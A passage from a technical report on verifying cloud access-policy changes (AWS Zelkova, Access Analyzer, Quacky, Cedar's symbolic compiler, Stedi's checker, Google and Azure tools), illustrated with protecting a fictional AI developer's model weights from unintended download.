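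Checking a policy against a fixed reference doesn't detect new access that the reference allows. If the reference lets anyone in the research department download the weights, the policy can expand access from two people to the whole department and still pass every check. Comparing each version with the previous one would show every expansion. A looser reference allows more expansion to go undetected, and security teams have a reason to write loose references because tight ones block more legitimate work.

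Comparing a changed policy with both its previous version and a reference policy takes little extra work and covers the gaps left by either comparison alone, provided that the two results are handled differently. Access that the previous version did not allow is often legitimate, so a person should review it. Access beyond what the reference allows should block the change, because the reference sets limits in advance that nobody may override during routine review.

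### Comparing lists of findings

Reviewers need a description of new access that is short enough to read. The thesis *Margrave* presents a later version of the Margrave tool, which returns a complete list of the scenarios in which a change has consequences. *Stratified Abstraction of Access Control Policies* argues that AWS's policy language is too rich for such a list to be practical. Access Analyzer instead recomputes who has access whenever a resource's policy changes. Users archive findings about access they intended to grant, so a new finding signals a change that may need attention.

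The algorithm usually reports far fewer findings than it could. AWS randomly sampled 1,387 policies in use and kept the 165 with at least ten possible findings. For 64% of these, the algorithm reported at most a fifth of the possible findings.

A change can open access without producing a new finding, however. One example policy in *Stratified Abstraction* allows requests from network a, from network b and from organisation 2. It then denies requests from network b unless they come from organisation 1. The algorithm reports three findings:

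- network a, any organisation
- any network, organisation 2
- network b, organisation 1

The second finding, "any network, organisation 2", is slightly too broad, because the policy denies organisation 2 access from network b. Suppose someone edits the deny statement to exempt organisation 2 as well. Organisation 2 gains access from network b, but the algorithm returns the same three findings, because the second already covers the new requests. Anyone who approved that finding has in effect accepted this access in advance. A team that watches only for new findings will not learn that the policy has become broader, but CheckNoNewAccess should report the change.

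### Counting what a change opens

In December 2021 AWS broadened the policy that its automated support systems use and mistakenly included GetObject, which let those systems read the contents of stored files. Eiers and colleagues recount that a bot published the change on GitHub, several users objected, and AWS removed the action. A check for new access would not have distinguished the mistaken version from the corrected one, because both are broader than the original.

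Eiers and colleagues propose measuring how much broader a policy has become. Their open-source tool, Quacky, builds an automaton that accepts requests allowed by the new policy but not the old one. It then counts the accepting paths, each of which corresponds to one request, up to a maximum string length. This is far faster than finding requests one at a time with a solver. On a small policy with names of up to 21 characters, the solver Z3 found 3,125 requests in 20 minutes, while Quacky counted all 2.2 × 10¹² within a second. For the 546 variants, the average time per comparison ranged from less than a second to almost three minutes, depending on the original policy.

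For simplified versions of the support policy, with resource names of up to 100 characters, Quacky gives these totals:

| Version | Actions allowed | Requests allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 24 | 4.09 × 10¹³⁸ |
| With GetObject | 47 | 2.22 × 10²⁰⁵ |
| Corrected | 46 | 1.78 × 10²⁰⁵ |

In Eiers and colleagues' figures, removing GetObject lowers the number of allowed requests by only about a fifth, although they write that the action makes the policy more permissive by almost an order of magnitude. Removing a different action, DescribeJob, leaves the count unchanged to three digits, so the count does show that GetObject has the larger effect. But the corrected policy allows about 4 × 10⁶⁶ times as many requests as the original, so anyone who used the count as an alarm would have rejected the correction too.

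The count measures possible names rather than harm. Files can have long names, so allowing an action on any file adds an enormous number of requests, almost all for files that don't exist. Allowing access to one particular file adds very few, even if that file holds the weights of the developer's best model.

Counting is more useful when it covers a small set of users or resources that actually exist. In another example from Eiers and colleagues, a policy admits two exact user identifiers and any identifier that matches a pattern ending in a wildcard. Quacky counts 8.39 × 10¹⁰ admitted identifiers of up to 20 characters, but only two if the pattern is removed. Quacky can also restrict the count to a known list of users or resources. For the weights bucket, it would be useful to show beside every change how many existing principals can download the newest model, because a reviewer would notice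 if that number rose from two to three.

### Summaries that a program checks

Vatsa and colleagues use a language model to describe a policy or a change, but they don't assume the description is correct. They had first tested whether language models could reason about policies directly, by asking them to predict the outcome of 20 requests for each of 587 AWS policies. Half of the requests should have succeeded, so guessing would score about 50%. The reasoning models scored between 59% and 68%. The test used models available in 2025. Newer ones may do better, but a reviewer would still need a way to tell when a fluent summary was wrong.

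The tool PolicySummarizer builds on Quacky. It constructs an automaton for the requests that the new policy allows and the old one doesn't, then extracts a regular expression that matches exactly the resources involved in those requests, up to a length limit. These expressions can be unreadable. For one policy that makes a musician's songs and lyrics public, the expression ran to more than 4,000 characters. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4, then rewrites the expression in a shorter form. For the musician's policy, the shorter form is essentially two paths with wildcards.

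PolicySummarizer next compares the model's short expression with the exact one. It counts the strings that match both and divides by the number that match at least one. A score of 1 means that the two expressions match the same strings up to the length limit, and 0 means that no string within that limit matches both. If the score falls below a threshold the user sets, the tool returns the exact expression instead.

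Vatsa and colleagues tested this on 546 pairs of original and edited policies. In 346 pairs, the edit opened some access, and the model produced a valid summary for 340 of them. The summary was exact in 298 cases, but in 25 it had little or no overlap with the access that had opened. These figures are for the best of five attempts, so a tool that showed users the model's first answer without checking it would presumably do worse.

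In the user study, the 41 participants compared two equivalent policies again, this time with PolicySummarizer's help. The number who correctly answered that no paths had been added rose from 18 to 39, and for removed paths it rose from 16 to 38. Everyone saw the raw policies first, so some of the improvement may come from practice. Vatsa and colleagues estimate that practice alone would have raised the scores to no more than about 29. They also acknowledge that an ordinary equivalence check would have solved this task. The study therefore provides little evidence of how well people judge a summary of a change that allows new access.

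For the model weights, the threshold must be exactly 1. Suppose an edit opens every file in folder 1 and also one file in folder 2, which contains the newest model. A summary that mentions only folder 1 omits one string out of a huge number, so it scores just under 1. Vatsa and colleagues recommend a threshold of 1 for high-assurance reviews, but note that even then the agreement covers only names up to a chosen length, which was 100 characters in their AWS tests.

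PolicySummarizer also describes only resources. For Edit B, it could show the developer that the edit opened the folders of the newer models, but not that it opened them to Ben. Vatsa and colleagues say that the method could be extended to principals, since the automaton already contains them.

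## Why can policies that each pass a check grant forbidden access together?

Suppose Ben's own policy lets him download from every bucket in the developer's account, and only an explicit deny in the weights bucket's policy stops him from downloading the weights. Deleting that deny gives him access, but CheckNoNewAccess should still return PASS because it compares only the two versions of the bucket's policy and treats implicit and explicit denies alike.

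Barnett and colleagues show that combining the results from each policy gives wrong answers once an account delegates access to its roles, even if the checker distinguishes the two kinds of deny.

### Ace and the Photo bucket

In one example, a role called Ace is in account 111 and a bucket called Photo is in account 222. Ace requests GetObject on a file in Photo. Because the request crosses accounts, both the bucket's policy and a policy in Ace's account must grant the access.

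| Case | Photo's policy | Ace's policy | AWS's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | allows GetObject for account 111 | none | deny |
| B | none | allows GetObject on Photo | deny |
| C | allows GetObject for account 111 | allows GetObject on Photo | allow |

In case A, the bucket's owner trusts account 111, but nobody in that account has given Ace permission. In case B, Ace has permission from its own account but not from the bucket's owner.

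Case C has both approvals, even though Photo's policy never mentions Ace. The policy names account 111, which stands for that account's administrator, and the administrator passes the access on by attaching a policy to Ace. This is called *delegation*, and it lets a bucket's owner share files with a partner without knowing which users and roles the partner has. A principal can delegate only access that it has.

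Suppose Zelkova analyses each policy separately, with Ace as the principal. In case C, Photo's policy doesn't allow the request, because "111/Ace" and "111" are different strings, while Ace's policy does. The answers are "no" and "yes". They are the same in case B, because a missing policy allows nothing. But AWS denies the request in case B and allows it in case C, so any rule that uses only these two answers gets one of the cases wrong. Separating implicit from explicit denies doesn't help, because both "no" answers are implicit denies.

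Under a rule that requires two "yes" answers, a security team would wrongly conclude in case C that Ace can't read Photo. The team could more cautiously assume that Ace can read any bucket that Ace's own policy allows. That assumption never misses access across accounts, but it raises a false alarm in case B. A role whose policy allows every action on every resource would appear able to read every bucket on AWS, including those of other companies.

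The fictional developer could have the same problem if it moved its researchers to a second account and let that account download from the weights bucket. A reviewer might test the bucket's policy with each researcher as the principal and find that it grants none of them access. But any researcher whose own policy already allows downloads from all buckets would gain access at once, and the second account's administrators could then give more people access without changing the bucket's policy. A bound that named only Ana and Serve would reject the edit to the bucket's policy, because the account is neither of them. But if the developer had a good reason to include the account in the bound, the bound would also allow access for everyone to whom the account delegates it.

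### Joining formulas instead of answers

Barnett and colleagues' solution, IAM-MultiPolicyAnalyzer, uses Zelkova to translate individual policies and adds a small modelling language to describe how AWS's authorisation engine combines them. The engine's programmers wrote it for speed, so translating its code directly would have produced formulas that people and solvers struggle with. The public documentation was too far removed from the code to compare the two closely. The modelling language sits between the code and the documentation, so that each line of the model corresponds to a line of the engine.

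The language's main expression takes a context, a policy and an outcome, such as "allow". The expression is true of a request if the policy gives that outcome in that context. The context includes a principal, which doesn't have to be the one that sent the request. The model can therefore evaluate Photo's policy twice, once as if Ace had sent the request and once as if account 111 had.

For case C, the model defines three conditions:

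- AllowI: the principal is Ace, and Ace's identity-based policy allows the request.
- AllowR: Photo's policy allows the request with Ace as the principal.
- AllowDelegateR: the sender is a role or a user, and Photo's policy allows the same action on the same resource with account 111 as the principal.

The final rule is

AllowI and (AllowR or AllowDelegateR)

Zelkova translates Ace's policy into "the principal is 111/Ace, the action is GetObject and the resource begins with Photo/" and Photo's policy into "the principal is 111 and the action is GetObject". AllowR is false because 111/Ace is not 111. AllowDelegateR replaces the principal with 111, so it is true whenever the action is GetObject. The whole rule therefore reduces to "the action is GetObject and the resource begins with Photo/". The solver can find a request that satisfies this, such as one for Photo/cat.jpg, which disproves any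 claim that Ace can't read the bucket. The formula is unsatisfiable in case A, where AllowI is false, and in case B, where AllowR and AllowDelegateR are both false.

All three conditions refer to the same action and resource. Suppose Photo's policy let account 111 download only from the folder Photo/public/, and Ace's policy allowed downloads only from Photo/private/. Each policy allows some download from the bucket, so separate queries would both return "yes". But no file is in both folders, so Ace can't download anything. The tool avoids this error by joining the formulas before the solver runs, so the solver must find one request that satisfies both policies.

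The engine checks explicit denies first. In the simplified version that Barnett and colleagues publish, the request fails if Photo's policy explicitly denies either Ace or account 111, or if Ace's own policy explicitly denies it. A model that tracks denies this way also catches the edit that let Ben download the weights. Comparing the combined permissions before and after the edit gives Ben's download as a counterexample, although neither policy allows anything new by itself.

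The modelling language has six types of principal, including root users and temporary sessions of a role, and for some of them the model includes longer chains of delegation. The model describes what each principal can do under a given set of policies. Whether Ace could first take on another role or edit a policy is a separate question.

### Does the model match the engine?

A joined formula is useful only if the model combines policies the same way AWS does. Barnett and colleagues checked this with conformance testing, which runs different implementations on the same inputs and compares the results. They compared their model with AWS's engine and with a program they wrote by hand to follow AWS's public documentation.

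Each of about 1,500 tests consisted of a set of policies and one request. Randomly generated policies and requests would mostly have been meaningless, so the researchers varied the features that affect how the engine combines policies: which policy types are present, and whether each policy allows, implicitly denies or explicitly denies the relevant principals. They didn't test different ways of writing a policy that gives the same result, because they considered Zelkova's treatment of single policies well tested already.

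The model and the engine gave the same result on every test. The program based on the documentation got two edge cases wrong, and AWS has since corrected the documentation. One case involved `NotPrincipal`, which applies a statement to everyone except the principals it lists. The documentation hadn't fully explained how `NotPrincipal` in a resource-based policy interacts with permissions boundaries. It now includes a warning against using `NotPrincipal` in a deny statement for users or roles that have a permissions boundary. An outside tool built only from the earlier documentation could have had the same two errors.

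The roughly 1,500 tests are good evidence that the model combines policies the way the engine does, though they can't prove that the two always agree. There are far fewer combinations of policy types and outcomes than possible policy texts. The tests are much weaker evidence about unusual conditions inside a single policy, where an error in Zelkova would carry over into the combined result. Because the engine is closed source, outsiders can send it test requests but can't compare the model with its code.

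The extra reasoning is fast enough to run on every policy change. On a million randomly chosen requests from several Amazon services, the tool's median response time was 182 milliseconds, and it answered 99% within 349 milliseconds.

Barnett and colleagues also compared the tool with an earlier workaround, in which an Amazon security tool merged several policies into one so that Zelkova could analyse them. The security tool audits which principals can access sensitive customer data, such as payment and health records. On 3,819 of its requests, the old and new methods always gave the same result. The new method took about 100 milliseconds longer on average, and no more than 332 milliseconds longer for 99% of requests.

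The requests in this comparison involved only identity-based policies and service control policies, so they didn't test delegation through a bucket's policy. The security team switched to the new model anyway, partly because conformance testing gave the team more confidence in it. The switch also let the team include resource-based policies in its audits, which the old workaround had left out.

### How Amazon checks service control policies

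One edit to a service control policy can affect thousands of principals across an organisation. An internal Amazon tool checks proposed changes to the company's own service control policies before they take effect. The tool sends the proposed policies to IAM-MultiPolicyAnalyzer together with the principals' identity-based policies. It checks that the change neither allows new access that is forbidden nor blocks access that Amazon's applications need.

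A service control policy grants no access, but loosening one can open access that other policies already allow. Suppose every engineer at the fictional developer has an identity-based policy that allows all storage actions, and a service control policy stops everyone except Ana and Serve from downloading the weights. If somebody removes that restriction, every engineer can download them. Comparing only the old and new service control policies would show that the new one is broader, but any harmless loosening would give the same result. Including the identity-based policies in the comparison shows whether anyone gains access to the weights.

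Tightening a service control policy can cause an outage. Akaike (2026), in *IAM Policy Simulator has migrated to the IAM console with added features*, explains that service control policies must allow a request at every level from the top of the organisation down to the account. Organisations normally meet this requirement with the FullAWSAccess policy, which allows everything. Suppose an administrator replaces it at one level with a policy that denies requests outside the Tokyo region but allows nothing. Requests within Tokyo then fail too, because no policy at that level allows them. If Serve's account were below that level, Serve could no longer load the model. A check for lost access would catch this before customers noticed.

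In Amazon's check, as Barnett and colleagues describe it, the tool sends identity-based policies but not bucket policies. It could therefore miss a principal whose access comes only from a bucket's policy, unless another check covers that case.

Another Amazon service sets up resources in customers' accounts automatically, and it uses the model to check whether the customer's policies will allow each step. If they won't, the service can work with the customer to fix the problem before setup starts.

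### Internal access findings

In June 2025, AWS added a related feature, internal access findings, to IAM Access Analyzer. AWS's *IAM Access Analyzer findings* explains that an external analyzer trusts every principal inside the account or organisation that the customer chooses, so it doesn't report their access. It would report that a stranger could download the weights, but not that Ben could.

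For internal findings, the customer selects the resources to monitor, and the analyzer reports each user or role that has a possible access path to them. Karen Haberkorn, AWS's director of product management for identity, told IT Brew that most tools focus on the access users already have, while AWS uses proof to answer the "harder question of who could access it" (*How AWS IAM stays busy behind the scenes*, 2025). "Could" here means that the current policies allow the access, whether or not the principal has ever used it.

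Barnett and colleagues wrote that AWS was building customer tools on their model, such as tools to audit who has access to what. Internal access findings fit that description, although AWS attributed them only to "automated reasoning" when it announced them and did not name the model.

According to AWS's *Understand how IAM Access Analyzer findings work*, the analysis combines identity-based policies, resource-based policies, permissions boundaries, service control policies and resource control policies. These types matter most for the weights. The analyzer should therefore report Ben after someone deletes the deny statement, even though CheckNoNewAccess passes the edit. The analyzer also produces a new finding if a principal it has already reported gets different permissions or conditions.

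AWS's *IAM Access Analyzer supported resource types for external and internal access* lists fifteen resource types for external access findings and six for internal access findings. The table shows the most relevant types.

| Resource | External findings | Internal findings |
|---|---|---|
| Storage buckets, including directory buckets | yes | yes |
| DynamoDB tables and streams | yes | yes |
| RDS database and cluster snapshots | yes | yes |
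| Encryption keys | yes | no |
| Roles | yes | no |
| Stored secrets | yes | no |

Internal findings don't cover encryption keys, which is a serious problem for the fictional developer. The findings would show that Ana and Serve can download the encrypted weights, but not that Ben can decrypt them. If someone gave Ana permission to decrypt, she could read the weights by herself, and no internal finding would show the change.

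AWS says the analyzer monitors the selected resources daily, and new access appears as a finding only after the next scan. Customers can have AWS notify their engineers when a finding appears. But if an edit gives Ben access to the weights in the morning and somebody reverses it that afternoon, a scan that night won't report the access, even though Ben may still have a copy of the weights.

Large organisations may not be able to use the feature, because AWS can't produce internal findings for an organisation with more than 70,000 users and roles. AWS (2025) extended the feature to its GovCloud regions in July 2025, but customers need a separate analyzer in each region, and they pay for each resource they monitor.

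### Customers can test a combined change but not prove it safe

Unlike Amazon, AWS's customers can't run a proof across several policies before a change takes effect. The custom policy checks analyse one policy at a time. Customers can also preview the findings that a proposed resource policy would produce, but AWS's *Preview access* describes this only for public and cross-account access, so a preview wouldn't show that Ben had gained access within the developer's own account. After the change, customers can see the policies' combined result in internal access findings.

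AWS Greenlight, an early-release service, uses automated reasoning to control which tools an AI agent may call. Teams can preview which scenarios and recorded calls a proposed change to a tool policy would block, according to Help Net Security's *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (2026). That would help a team limit an agent's tool use, but it wouldn't show which users and roles can read the weights.

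The IAM policy simulator is the closest substitute for a combined proof. It evaluates identity-based policies, a permissions boundary, service control policies and a resource-based policy together, without sending a real request. Since 30 July 2026, customers have been able to test a complete proposed hierarchy of service control policies through its API. Akaike tried this with the policy that denies requests outside Tokyo, this time keeping FullAWSAccess at every level. The simulator allowed a download request in Tokyo and denied the same request in a US region.

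Akaike also tested two roles with identical policies against a bucket in another account. The bucket's policy named only one of the roles. Through the API, the simulator correctly allowed that role and denied the other. The simulator's web console can't run this test because it has no field for the account that owns the bucket. It treats the bucket as part of the role's own account, so it can report that a request is allowed when AWS would deny it.

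AWS's *IAM policy testing with the IAM policy simulator* warns that results can differ from live behaviour in some advanced configurations, such as when a principal uses one role to assume another. The simulator also ignores resource control policies. If only such a policy stops Ben from downloading the weights, the simulator will report that he can.

More importantly, the simulator tests only the requests a user specifies. A developer with 300 principals and one weights file could simulate GetObject and Decrypt for each principal, which takes only 600 tests per proposed change. Choosing the context values is harder. Suppose the new policies let Ben download the weights, but only from one internet address. If the test doesn't supply an address, the simulator returns an implicit deny. According to AWS's *How to simulate policies*, the response lists missing context values, except those that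 only a service control policy refers to. The developer would then know to supply an address, but would still have to guess the right one. A solver would find it, because the address is a variable in the formula.

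## What can be proved outside AWS's own permission system?

AWS customers can't inspect the engine that decides their requests or the program that turns their policies into formulas. Both are public for Cedar, an open-source policy language that AWS developed for use inside other applications. When a user asks to do something in such an application, the application passes the request to Cedar's engine, which allows or denies it based on the application's policies. *Cedar* (Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues, 2024) describes how the language's design lets a solver, in principle, always settle questions about a policy.

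Cedar policies don't control AWS resources directly. To use Cedar, the fictional developer could put a download service in front of the weights bucket and have it check each request against the Cedar policies. The service's AWS role would have GetObject but not Decrypt, so the service could hand out only ciphertext. A proof about the Cedar policies would cover only downloads through the service, so AWS's own policies would still have to stop people from downloading directly from the bucket.

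### What Cedar leaves out

A Cedar policy resembles a single AWS statement. It either permits or forbids requests. Cedar combines policies the way AWS combines statements, so a forbid policy acts as an explicit deny.

Users, files and other objects are *entities*. An entity can have attributes and belong to other entities, as a user belongs to a team. The application supplies these facts with each request for a decision. A *schema* lists the entity types, their attributes and the actions that apply to them.

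A question is *decidable* if some procedure always answers it correctly in a finite time. To keep questions about policies decidable, Cedar's designers limited what a policy can express:

- A policy has no general loops and cannot change any data.
- It can search only by testing whether something belongs to a set or a group.
- It can add and subtract integers, but can multiply them only by a constant.
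- It can test text only for equality or against a pattern with wildcards.
- An entity of one type never counts as an entity of another type.

Rego, the language of the popular tool Open Policy Agent, has fewer limits than Cedar and lets users write recursive rules and define their own kinds of hierarchy. Cutler and colleagues point out that Rego builds on Datalog, and that no procedure can decide in every case whether two Datalog programs are equivalent. Cedar's limits seem mild by comparison. The researchers translated a sample of AWS policies into Cedar by hand and found it fairly straightforward. They didn't build an automatic translator, so Cedar's proofs don't apply to a customer's existing AWS policies.

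### A policy for the weights and a proposed edit

Suppose the download service has this policy:

```
permit (
  principal == User::"Ana",
  action == Action::"download",
  resource in Bucket::"weights"
);
```

The schema allows users to belong to teams and files to belong to buckets. An engineer proposes to replace the second line with

```
  principal in Team::"custodians",
```

because Ana is the only custodian and naming a team seems tidier. Any test that uses the team's current membership will give the same result before and after the edit.

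Cedar's *symbolic compiler* translates both versions into formulas. It handles each combination of principal type, action and resource type separately, and here the only combination is a user downloading a file. The user and the file are variables, as they would be in Zelkova. The memberships are unknown too, so the solver can put any user in any team. The query for new access, "new and not old", simplifies to

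principal ≠ Ana, and custodians ∈ teams(principal), and weights ∈ buckets(resource)

The query "new and not old" is satisfiable. One counterexample is a request from Ben for a file in the weights bucket, with facts that make Ben a custodian. The reverse query, "old and not new", is also satisfiable, because Ana might not be a custodian. The edited policy and the original are therefore incomparable, meaning that each can allow a request the other denies.

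The counterexample matters even though Ben isn't a custodian today, because the edit gives control of the weights to whoever maintains the team's membership. Once the edit takes effect, that person can give Ben the encrypted file without changing any policy, and a check that runs only when policies change will not detect this.

### From policy to formula

The compiler gives each Cedar type a counterpart that solvers can handle.

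| In Cedar | In the formula |
|---|---|
| integer | 64-bit vector |
| text | string |
| set | set |
| entity | a typed value containing a text identifier |
| optional attribute | either a value or "none" |
| attributes and memberships of entities | functions whose values the solver chooses |

The formula also has to represent errors, because the engine ignores any policy that produces one (*How We Built Cedar*, 2024). This is dangerous for a forbid policy. Suppose a policy forbids downloads of files whose attribute `secret` is true, and one file lacks the attribute. Reading the missing attribute causes an error, the engine ignores the policy, and a permit policy can let the request through.

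Cedar's validator catches this mistake by requiring a policy to check that an optional attribute exists before reading it. Policies can be used without validation, but according to Cedar's documentation, the symbolic compiler assumes that policies have the correct types and covers only data that conform to the schema. A developer who relies on the analysis should therefore load only policies that pass validation and data that conform to the schema.

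Memberships create another difficulty because an unconstrained solver could put team A inside team B and team B inside team A, which a real hierarchy never allows, and report a false violation. The rule "for every team, the team is not inside itself" is meant to prevent this, but rules about every possible team make the problem undecidable, and solvers then time out or return "unknown".

Cutler and colleagues instead write the rules only for entities that the policy's expressions refer to. For teams A and B, these are:

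- A is not inside itself, and neither is B.
- If A is inside B, then A is also inside everything that contains B.
- If B is inside A, then B is also inside everything that contains A.

If teams A and B were each inside the other, the second rule would put A inside everything that contains B, including A itself. That contradicts the first rule, so the solver can rule out the loop without reasoning about any other team.

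The solver may still produce impossible facts about entities outside this list. *SymCert* (Torlak, 2026) gives the example of a policy that lets users of a learning platform take introductory computer science courses. The solver correctly finds a course that a user may take, but it also puts a category called "All" inside itself. Another component repairs such loops and outputs a finite set of facts, so the counterexample describes a situation that could occur.

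### What the Lean proofs cover

The main theorem of Cutler and colleagues concerns two policy expressions, e₁ and e₂, that the validator has accepted. Let T(e) mean "e evaluates to true without an error", and let W be the membership rules above. The theorem states that the formula

W and (T(e₁) differs from T(e₂))

is unsatisfiable exactly when e₁ and e₂ are true of the same inputs, for every well-formed input that fits the schema. This makes the analysis sound. It also makes it *complete*, meaning that the analysis never reports a difference that doesn't exist.

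In 2024 this proof existed only on paper, though the researchers had begun to redo it in Lean, a programming language and proof assistant that mechanically checks every step. In June 2025, AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis* announced the compiler's public release and reported that it included Lean proofs of both properties. Torlak describes the verified parts in detail and identifies what users still have to trust.

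| Part | Reason to trust it |
|---|---|
| Translation from policies to formulas | Lean proof |
| Membership rules | Lean proof |
| Conversion of the solver's output into a counterexample | Lean proof |
| SMT solver | none within the framework |
| Production code, written in Rust | random tests against the Lean model |

Torlak reports that the proofs caught subtle bugs in how the compiler simplified formulas and passed on errors. Adapting the proofs to each of three substantial new language features took between four and eight days.

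The evidence for the production code is weaker because it comes from tests rather than proof. Engineers generate random policies, data and requests, run them through both the Rust code and the Lean model, and compare the results. By 2024 this testing had found nearly two dozen bugs. *Access Control as Verified Parse Constraints* (2026) proposes generating the enforcement code from the specification, so that a proof rather than a set of tests links the two. This approach requires a much less expressive policy language.

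Zelkova's customers must trust that it translates policies into formulas correctly, which is one major assumption that Cedar removes.

### Speed and public tools

Cutler and colleagues timed the analysis on an edit that is easy to get wrong. The original policies each allowed one action by name, using `==`. The edit combined them into one policy that used `in` with a list of actions. Because `in` also matches members of the listed actions, the two versions are equivalent unless an unlisted action belongs to a listed one. The researchers added such an action to the schema to create a faulty case. Each time in the table is the median translation time plus the median solving time.

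| Application modelled | Equivalent edit | Faulty edit |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub-style repositories | 60.9 ms | 70.8 ms |
| Google Drive-style documents | 45.3 ms | 54.5 ms |
| To-do lists | 119.6 ms | 133.5 ms |

In Torlak's more recent evaluation, each query took less than 20 milliseconds to generate and less than 40 milliseconds to solve. A demonstration tool found possible mistakes in the policies of three of eight example applications.

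The faulty edit also shows a gap in policy comparison. Once a policy uses `in`, someone can grant access by adding an action to the schema without changing the policy. Comparing the old and new policies under the new schema will find no difference because their text is identical, so schema changes need review as much as policy changes do.

AWS's 2025 release includes a command-line tool that compares two sets of policies under one schema. For each combination of principal type, action and resource type, it reports one of the same four results as Zelkova. In AWS's example, an engineer moves a photo-sharing policy's rule about private photos into a separate forbid policy. The tool reports that the new set is less permissive, because owners can no longer see their own private photos. It can also find permit policies that have no effect. AWS describes the tool as a reference implementation and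 encourages others to build more sophisticated tools.

In November 2025 the Cedar project published a Rust version of the compiler as a library. According to Cedar (2025), the library can test whether one set of policies allows only requests that another also allows, whether two sets are equivalent, and whether two sets never allow the same request. When a test fails, it can return a counterexample containing the request and the data. Users have to install the solver cvc5 separately.

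Outside researchers have started using the compiler. *AutoCedar* (2026) presents a system that generates Cedar policies and checks them against requirements, many of which can also be written as Cedar policies. The fictional developer could likewise check its download service's policies against a reference policy that permits only Ana to download the weights.

### Proofs for systems that others designed

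Most organisations already have policies in some other system and can't rewrite them all in Cedar. Stedi, a company that stores and processes data for other businesses on AWS, wanted to prove that its staff could never read customers' data. *How Stedi Uses Automated Reasoning for Access Control Policy Verification* (Jeon, Conijn and Tcholakov, 2023) describes the system Stedi built, which adapts Backes and colleagues' method and runs on Z3.

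Stedi uses only roles, so the system combines all the statements attached to a role into one policy, R. It compares R with a second policy, S, that describes the sensitive access, and runs two checks.

| "S and not R" | "S and R" | Verdict | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| unsatisfiable | satisfiable | allowed | the role can do everything in S |
| satisfiable | unsatisfiable | prohibited | the role can do nothing in S |
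| satisfiable | satisfiable | inconclusive | the role can do part of S |
| unsatisfiable | unsatisfiable | inconclusive | S itself allows nothing |

The last row guards against an engineer mistyping S so that it matches no request. Every role is then trivially unable to do anything in S, so the system returns "inconclusive" instead of a false assurance.

In one test, S covered both reading and writing files in any bucket. The engineers expected three "allowed" roles and no inconclusive ones, but found an inconclusive role that could read files but not write them. Jeon and colleagues say the analyser had too little evidence to decide. But there was ample evidence that the role broke a secrecy rule, because it could read everything. To protect model weights, a developer should put only GetObject in S and accept only "prohibited" as a pass.

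An employee might also reach a customer's account by taking on one role after another. Stedi avoided searching for such chains by copying its organisation-level policies into each customer's account and then checking every role there.

In 2023, the system ignored conditions and couldn't analyse resource-based policies, so it would have missed the key policy that determines whether Ben can decrypt. On 1,000 randomly generated policies, half the checks finished within 58 milliseconds, but the slowest took more than 12 seconds, and the engineers had seen other checks take a minute or longer.

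IAMSpy, an open-source tool from the security company WithSecure, uses Z3 to answer questions about AWS policies, as Stedi's in-house system does. A user loads an exported copy of an account's policies and asks whether a principal can perform an action on a resource, or which principals can. Whether the answer is correct depends on how accurately the tool's developers have modelled AWS's rules for combining policies.

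*CloudSec* is a more general framework. Users describe the parts of a policy in a few lines of Python, and the framework produces the formulas for Z3 or cvc5. Its developers applied it to Tapis, a platform researchers use to manage data and run computations. They generated over 3,000 policies from one project's permissions, then proved that only users with an administrator role could read or write files in a protected directory. The fictional developer wants the same kind of guarantee for its weights.

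Some of the Tapis proofs succeeded with only one of the two solvers, so an organisation that builds its own checker should run more than one solver, as Zelkova does. CloudSec's developers had planned support for AWS policies but not yet built it when they described the tool in 2023.

### Google Cloud and Azure

Google Cloud attaches policies to a hierarchy of organisations, folders, projects and individual resources. Each resource inherits the policies of everything above it. *Model Checking Access Control Policies* (Gouglidis, Kagia and Hu, 2023) models these rules from Google's public documentation and analyses them with the model checker NuSMV, which explores every state that a finite model can reach and tests whether a stated property holds.

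The researchers took three examples from Google's website. In one, three people may upload files to a shared bucket, but only a data specialist may delete them. The checker confirmed that the uploaders had no permission to delete. The study shows that the method can work, but the checker is far from ready for real policy changes. The researchers wrote inherited permissions into the model by hand, used no conditions, and did not report comparing the model with Google's live service. Their model also has only two states, "grant" and "deny", so it can't follow a sequence of policy changes.

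On Google Cloud, moving a project to another folder replaces the permissions it inherited from the old folder with those of the new one. If the developer kept its weights there, such a move could let new people read them even though nobody had edited a policy.

Gouglidis and colleagues complain that cloud providers' built-in tools give administrators little control over which requirements they can formally verify. Google's Policy Simulator lets customers test a proposed change by re-evaluating access attempts from the past 90 days under the new policy and reporting those whose outcome would differ. This works well for finding out whether a change will interrupt ordinary work, but it is poor at detecting new access, because there is no request to replay if someone has never tried to download the weights.

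On Microsoft Azure, customers define roles as lists of permitted operations, often with wildcards, minus a list of exceptions. *Quantifying Azure RBAC Wildcard Overreach* (Parisel, 2025) presents Belshazaar, an open-source program that expands these patterns into explicit lists. It needs no solver, because Microsoft publishes a finite catalogue, which contained 15,481 management operations in June 2025. Comparing the lists for two versions of a role would show exactly which operations an edit adds.

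Azure custom roles can place a wildcard in the middle of an operation's name, so one pattern can unexpectedly match operations from different services. For example, `Microsoft.Net*ps/delete` covers deleting both storage backups and network security groups. Parisel found that about half of the operations in the catalogue could fall under a pattern that spans services. His search was designed to find the broadest patterns, however, so the figure doesn't show what customers write. Microsoft can also widen an existing role by adding an operation that matches its wildcard.

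Belshazaar's main limitation for model weights is that the catalogue Parisel analysed covers permissions to manage resources, not Azure's separate permissions for the data inside them. The program also analyses a role without considering who holds it or which resources it applies to.

Microsoft's tools for testing changes are previews and simulations. The "what-if" command for deployment templates lists the resources, including role assignments, that a deployment would create or alter, but doesn't work out the resulting access. A separate "What If" tool simulates a sign-in to show which sign-in policies would apply. Microsoft has used solver-based proof within Azure, but to check network rules rather than access permissions. *CloudSec* describes SecGuru, a closed-source tool that checks network connectivity policies with the Z3 solver.

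The systems differ most in what a pass means.

| System | Policies covered | Compares two versions? | Can outsiders run it? | What a pass means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar's analysis tools | Cedar | yes | yes | no new access, for any data that fit the schema |
| Stedi's system | AWS policies attached to roles, without conditions | not its purpose | no | the role's own policies allow none of the sensitive access |
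| IAMSpy | AWS | only by repeating a query | yes | the principal lacks the access in the tool's model of AWS |
| CloudSec | any that users define, including Tapis | yes | yes | the policies stay within the stated rule |
| Gouglidis and colleagues' model | three Google Cloud examples | no | yes | the property holds in a hand-built model |
| Google's Policy Simulator | Google Cloud | yes | customers | no replayed request changes its outcome |
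| Belshazaar | Azure roles | by comparing lists | yes | no verdict, only a list of permitted operations |
| Azure's "what-if" command | Azure deployments | yes | customers | no verdict on access, only a list of changed resources |

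## Can a forbidden access be reached later through permitted steps?

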